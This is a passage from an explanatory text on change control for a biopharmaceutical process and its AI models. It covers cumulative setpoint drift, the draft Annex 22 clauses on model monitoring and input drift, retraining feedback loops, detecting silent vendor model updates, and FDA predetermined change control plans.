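Control charts are even less able to detect a series of tiny deliberate changes. Suppose the company had rejected proposal A, the move to 32.7 °C, and an AI system then recommended lowering the setpoint by 0.1 °C. Under the company's definitions, any change to a critical process parameter is at least major. But 0.1 °C is only a third of the controller's normal variation, so an assessor might argue that it could not affect quality and class it as minor. The same argument would work the next time, and the time after that:

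| Move | New setpoint | Change from the previous setpoint | Change from the validated setpoint | Coldest the culture could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.9 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 32.6 °C |
| Second | 32.8 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.2 °C | 32.5 °C |
| Third | 32.7 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C | 32.4 °C |

After the third move, the company is running proposal A. The culture's temperature can fall below the registered limit of 32.5 °C. Nobody has assessed the full 0.3 °C change, because each assessor compared the new setpoint with the previous one and correctly found a difference of 0.1 °C.

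Staff would not see the problem in the product data. According to the company's equation, each move raises average clumped antibody by about 0.01 points, one-twentieth of the variation between batches at 33 °C. If staff also recalculated the chart's centre line after every move, the CUSUM would restart from zero each time and could never add up the increases.

The remedy is to measure every proposal from a fixed reference point, the last state of the process that experts assessed as a whole, which here is 33.0 °C. The company also sets a cumulative limit, such as 0.2 °C from the reference. A proposal that would take the setpoint beyond this limit needs a full assessment of the total change, however small the latest step. The reference moves only when the total change passes that assessment.

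Separate limits for each setting can still miss a combined effect. Suppose the company also caps the predicted rise in average clumped antibody since the last full assessment at 0.10 points. Lowering the temperature by 0.2 °C would add 0.02 points, and raising the standard feed by 6% would add 0.06. Together they would add about 0.104, exceeding the cap, because extra feed causes more clumping in a colder culture. A simple program can do this calculation across all open and completed changes. The company has to choose the limits itself and justify them from its studies.

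### What draft Annex 22 requires of a model in use

The company's AI models need similar attention. Section 10 of the EU's draft Annex 22 deals with models in operation, and its first four clauses cover changes and monitoring. As an example of how these clauses would work, consider the frozen regression that engineers use to choose a harvest day, which predicts the next day's level of clumped antibody.

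Clause 10.1 requires the company to put the model under change control before using it, together with the computer system around it and the whole process it assists. The company must evaluate any later change to these to decide whether the model needs retesting, and must fully justify a decision not to retest. The clause also covers changes to physical objects that the model uses as input. For example, a camera-based inspection model might need retesting after a change of vial.

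Clause 10.2, on configuration control, requires the company to have effective means of detecting unauthorised changes to the model. The company could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if the file does, and have software compare it with the approved code each time the model starts. It should do the same for the program that prepares the data, because if that program converted a reading into the wrong units, the predictions would be wrong even if the model hadn't changed.

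**Clause 10.3, performance monitoring.** The company must regularly check the model's performance using the measures defined for it. PIC/S gives deteriorating lighting as an example of what these checks could detect. The harvest model is easy to check because a sample taken the next day gives the right answer. The optimiser behind proposal B is much harder to check because the company tries only a few of its recommendations and never learns what the rest would have done.

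Clause 10.4, on input monitoring, requires the company to check whether the model's inputs still fall within the conditions described in its intended use, and to define measures of drift. These checks can reveal a problem before anyone knows whether the predictions are wrong. In the case Sachin Bhandari described, counting the deviation reports that contained none of the words the tool relied on could have exposed the mismatch at the packaging site within days.

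Checking each input against its own range is not enough, because it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose cell count and oxygen use normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. In one batch, cell count is 1.5 standard deviations above average and oxygen use is 1.5 below. Each value is unremarkable, but the combination is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations, puts this batch 6.7 units from the centre of the data. If both values had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance would have been about 1.5.

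Input checks can also miss real problems, so the company needs performance checks too. For example, a new bank of cells might clump more at the same cell count and oxygen use, and the predictions would go wrong while the inputs looked normal.

### How a successful change makes a model out of date

Proposal B works by running the process outside the conditions covered by the models' training data. The harvest model was trained on cultures between 32.7 and 33.3 °C. At 31.5 °C, the tank holds fewer cells and each makes more antibody, so the relationship between cell count and clumping may no longer hold.

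Suppose the model's typical error was 0.10 points at 33 °C, and at 31.5 °C it has the same scatter but also reads 0.15 points too low on average. Its typical error rises to √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18 points. The model itself has not changed, so its fingerprint still matches, but an engineer who trusts its readings may harvest too late.

The change request for proposal B should therefore list every model that uses data from the tank. From batch 215, the company could record the harvest model's predictions without acting on them, while engineers choose the harvest day from samples. Once it has enough batches at the new temperature, it can decide whether to keep, retrain or retire the model. At 20 batches a year, collecting 12 takes about seven months. Runs in small bioreactors could shorten the wait if the company has shown that these bioreactors behave like the tank.

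### Retraining on results that the model influenced

Romero-Obon and colleagues say that retraining a model should go through change control, with a recorded reason, an impact assessment, validation and approval before use. These steps will not protect the company if the new training data are misleading, which can happen as a result of following a model's advice.

Suppose a fall in oxygen on day 10 is a warning sign. Clumped antibody in these cultures averages 1.9% if engineers harvest on day 14, but 1.2%, the same as in normal batches, if they harvest on day 12. The harvest model learns the warning sign from old records, and engineers follow its recommendations. Clumped antibody now averages 1.2% whether or not oxygen falls.

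The company then retrains the model on the past year's batches. In these data, cultures with low oxygen turn out as well as any others because the first model had them harvested early. The new model therefore doesn't predict failure from low oxygen and stops recommending an early harvest. The next culture with low oxygen stays in the tank until day 14. Such cultures average 1.9% with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, so it has about a 34% chance of failing.

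Adding harvest day as an input would help only if some low-oxygen cultures had stayed in the tank until day 14. The company should keep the older batches in the training data and record what the model advised and whether engineers followed it. It can also run small low-oxygen bioreactors to day 14, which would be irresponsible with a batch meant for patients. Before approving the retrained model, experts should test it on cases that the earlier model's advice did not affect.

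A similar problem arises when people's approvals become training data. If Bhandari's client had retrained its tool on the ratings the quality team approved, each wrong "low" rating from the packaging site would have entered the data as a correct answer. To avoid this, experts should rate a sample of deviations without seeing the tool's suggestions.

### When a vendor updates a hosted model

A company that uses a language model on a vendor's servers cannot fingerprint the model file. Drapeau points out that the vendor may change the model's parameters, standing instructions, safety filters or supporting infrastructure on its own schedule. The company cannot start change control for a change it cannot see. The draft annex would keep such models out of critical uses, but an unnoticed update could still spoil the summaries and draft change requests they produce.

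Drapeau says the company should address the problem in its contract with the vendor before turning to its own procedures. The company should ask for a fixed, named version of the model, notice of any change to the components he lists, and a period when the old and new versions are both available so that it can compare them. If the vendor refuses, the company should limit the model to tasks in which someone checks every output against the original records.

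The company can also look for unannounced changes to the model by running a fixed set of questions with known answers. Because a language model's answers vary, the test needs a pass mark that allows for chance. Suppose the model normally answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the company investigates whenever it gets fewer than 90. If the model had not changed, a weekly test would raise a false alarm about once every 20 months. If an update cut accuracy to 85%, a single test would have about a 90% chance of detecting it. The company must keep the questions private so that they do not end up in the training data of a later version.

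When a test fails or a vendor reports a change after the fact, the company should:

1. stop using the model for GMP tasks and return to the manual procedure;
2. use its logs to find the last date on which the model passed;
3. recheck every output since then that influenced a decision;
4. record the event and assess the new version as a change, including whether its reviewers need to requalify.

The third step is manageable only if tests are frequent. At 500 recommendations a year, a weekly test leaves about ten to recheck if the first test after the change detects it, while an annual test could leave all 500.

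### Predetermined change control plans for devices

FDA lets companies agree some changes to an AI model in advance, but the scheme is for medical devices. Under section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a device maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

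FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides a plan into three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays:

- **Description of modifications.** The company states exactly what it intends to change. It might plan to retrain the model each year on images from two new types of scanner. "Improve accuracy" would be too vague.
- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It might require the software to detect at least 94% of pneumonia cases overall and 90% on each type of scanner.
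- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Retraining for new scanners might reduce accuracy on old ones, so the protocol must test both.

If a retrained version detects only 88% of cases on one scanner, the company cannot release it under the plan. Detecting a different disease would also be outside the plan and could need a new submission.

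Drug manufacturers cannot use these plans to change a process, although their inclusion in Romero-Obon and colleagues' table of FDA's views on AI in the pharmaceutical industry could suggest otherwise. Software that recommends a bioreactor temperature does not diagnose or treat patients, so it is not a medical device. A plan also authorises changes only to the device it describes, and the temperature used to make the antibody is part of a drug's manufacturing process. FDA's 2011 validation guidance refers companies to sections 314.70 and 601.12 for changes to that process. The nearest equivalent for planning such changes in advance is a change management protocol.

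The antibody company could still use the format for its own models. It could write down in advance when it will retrain the harvest model, which data it will use and what pass marks the model must meet, and ask the quality unit to approve the plan. Each retrained version would still go through change control.
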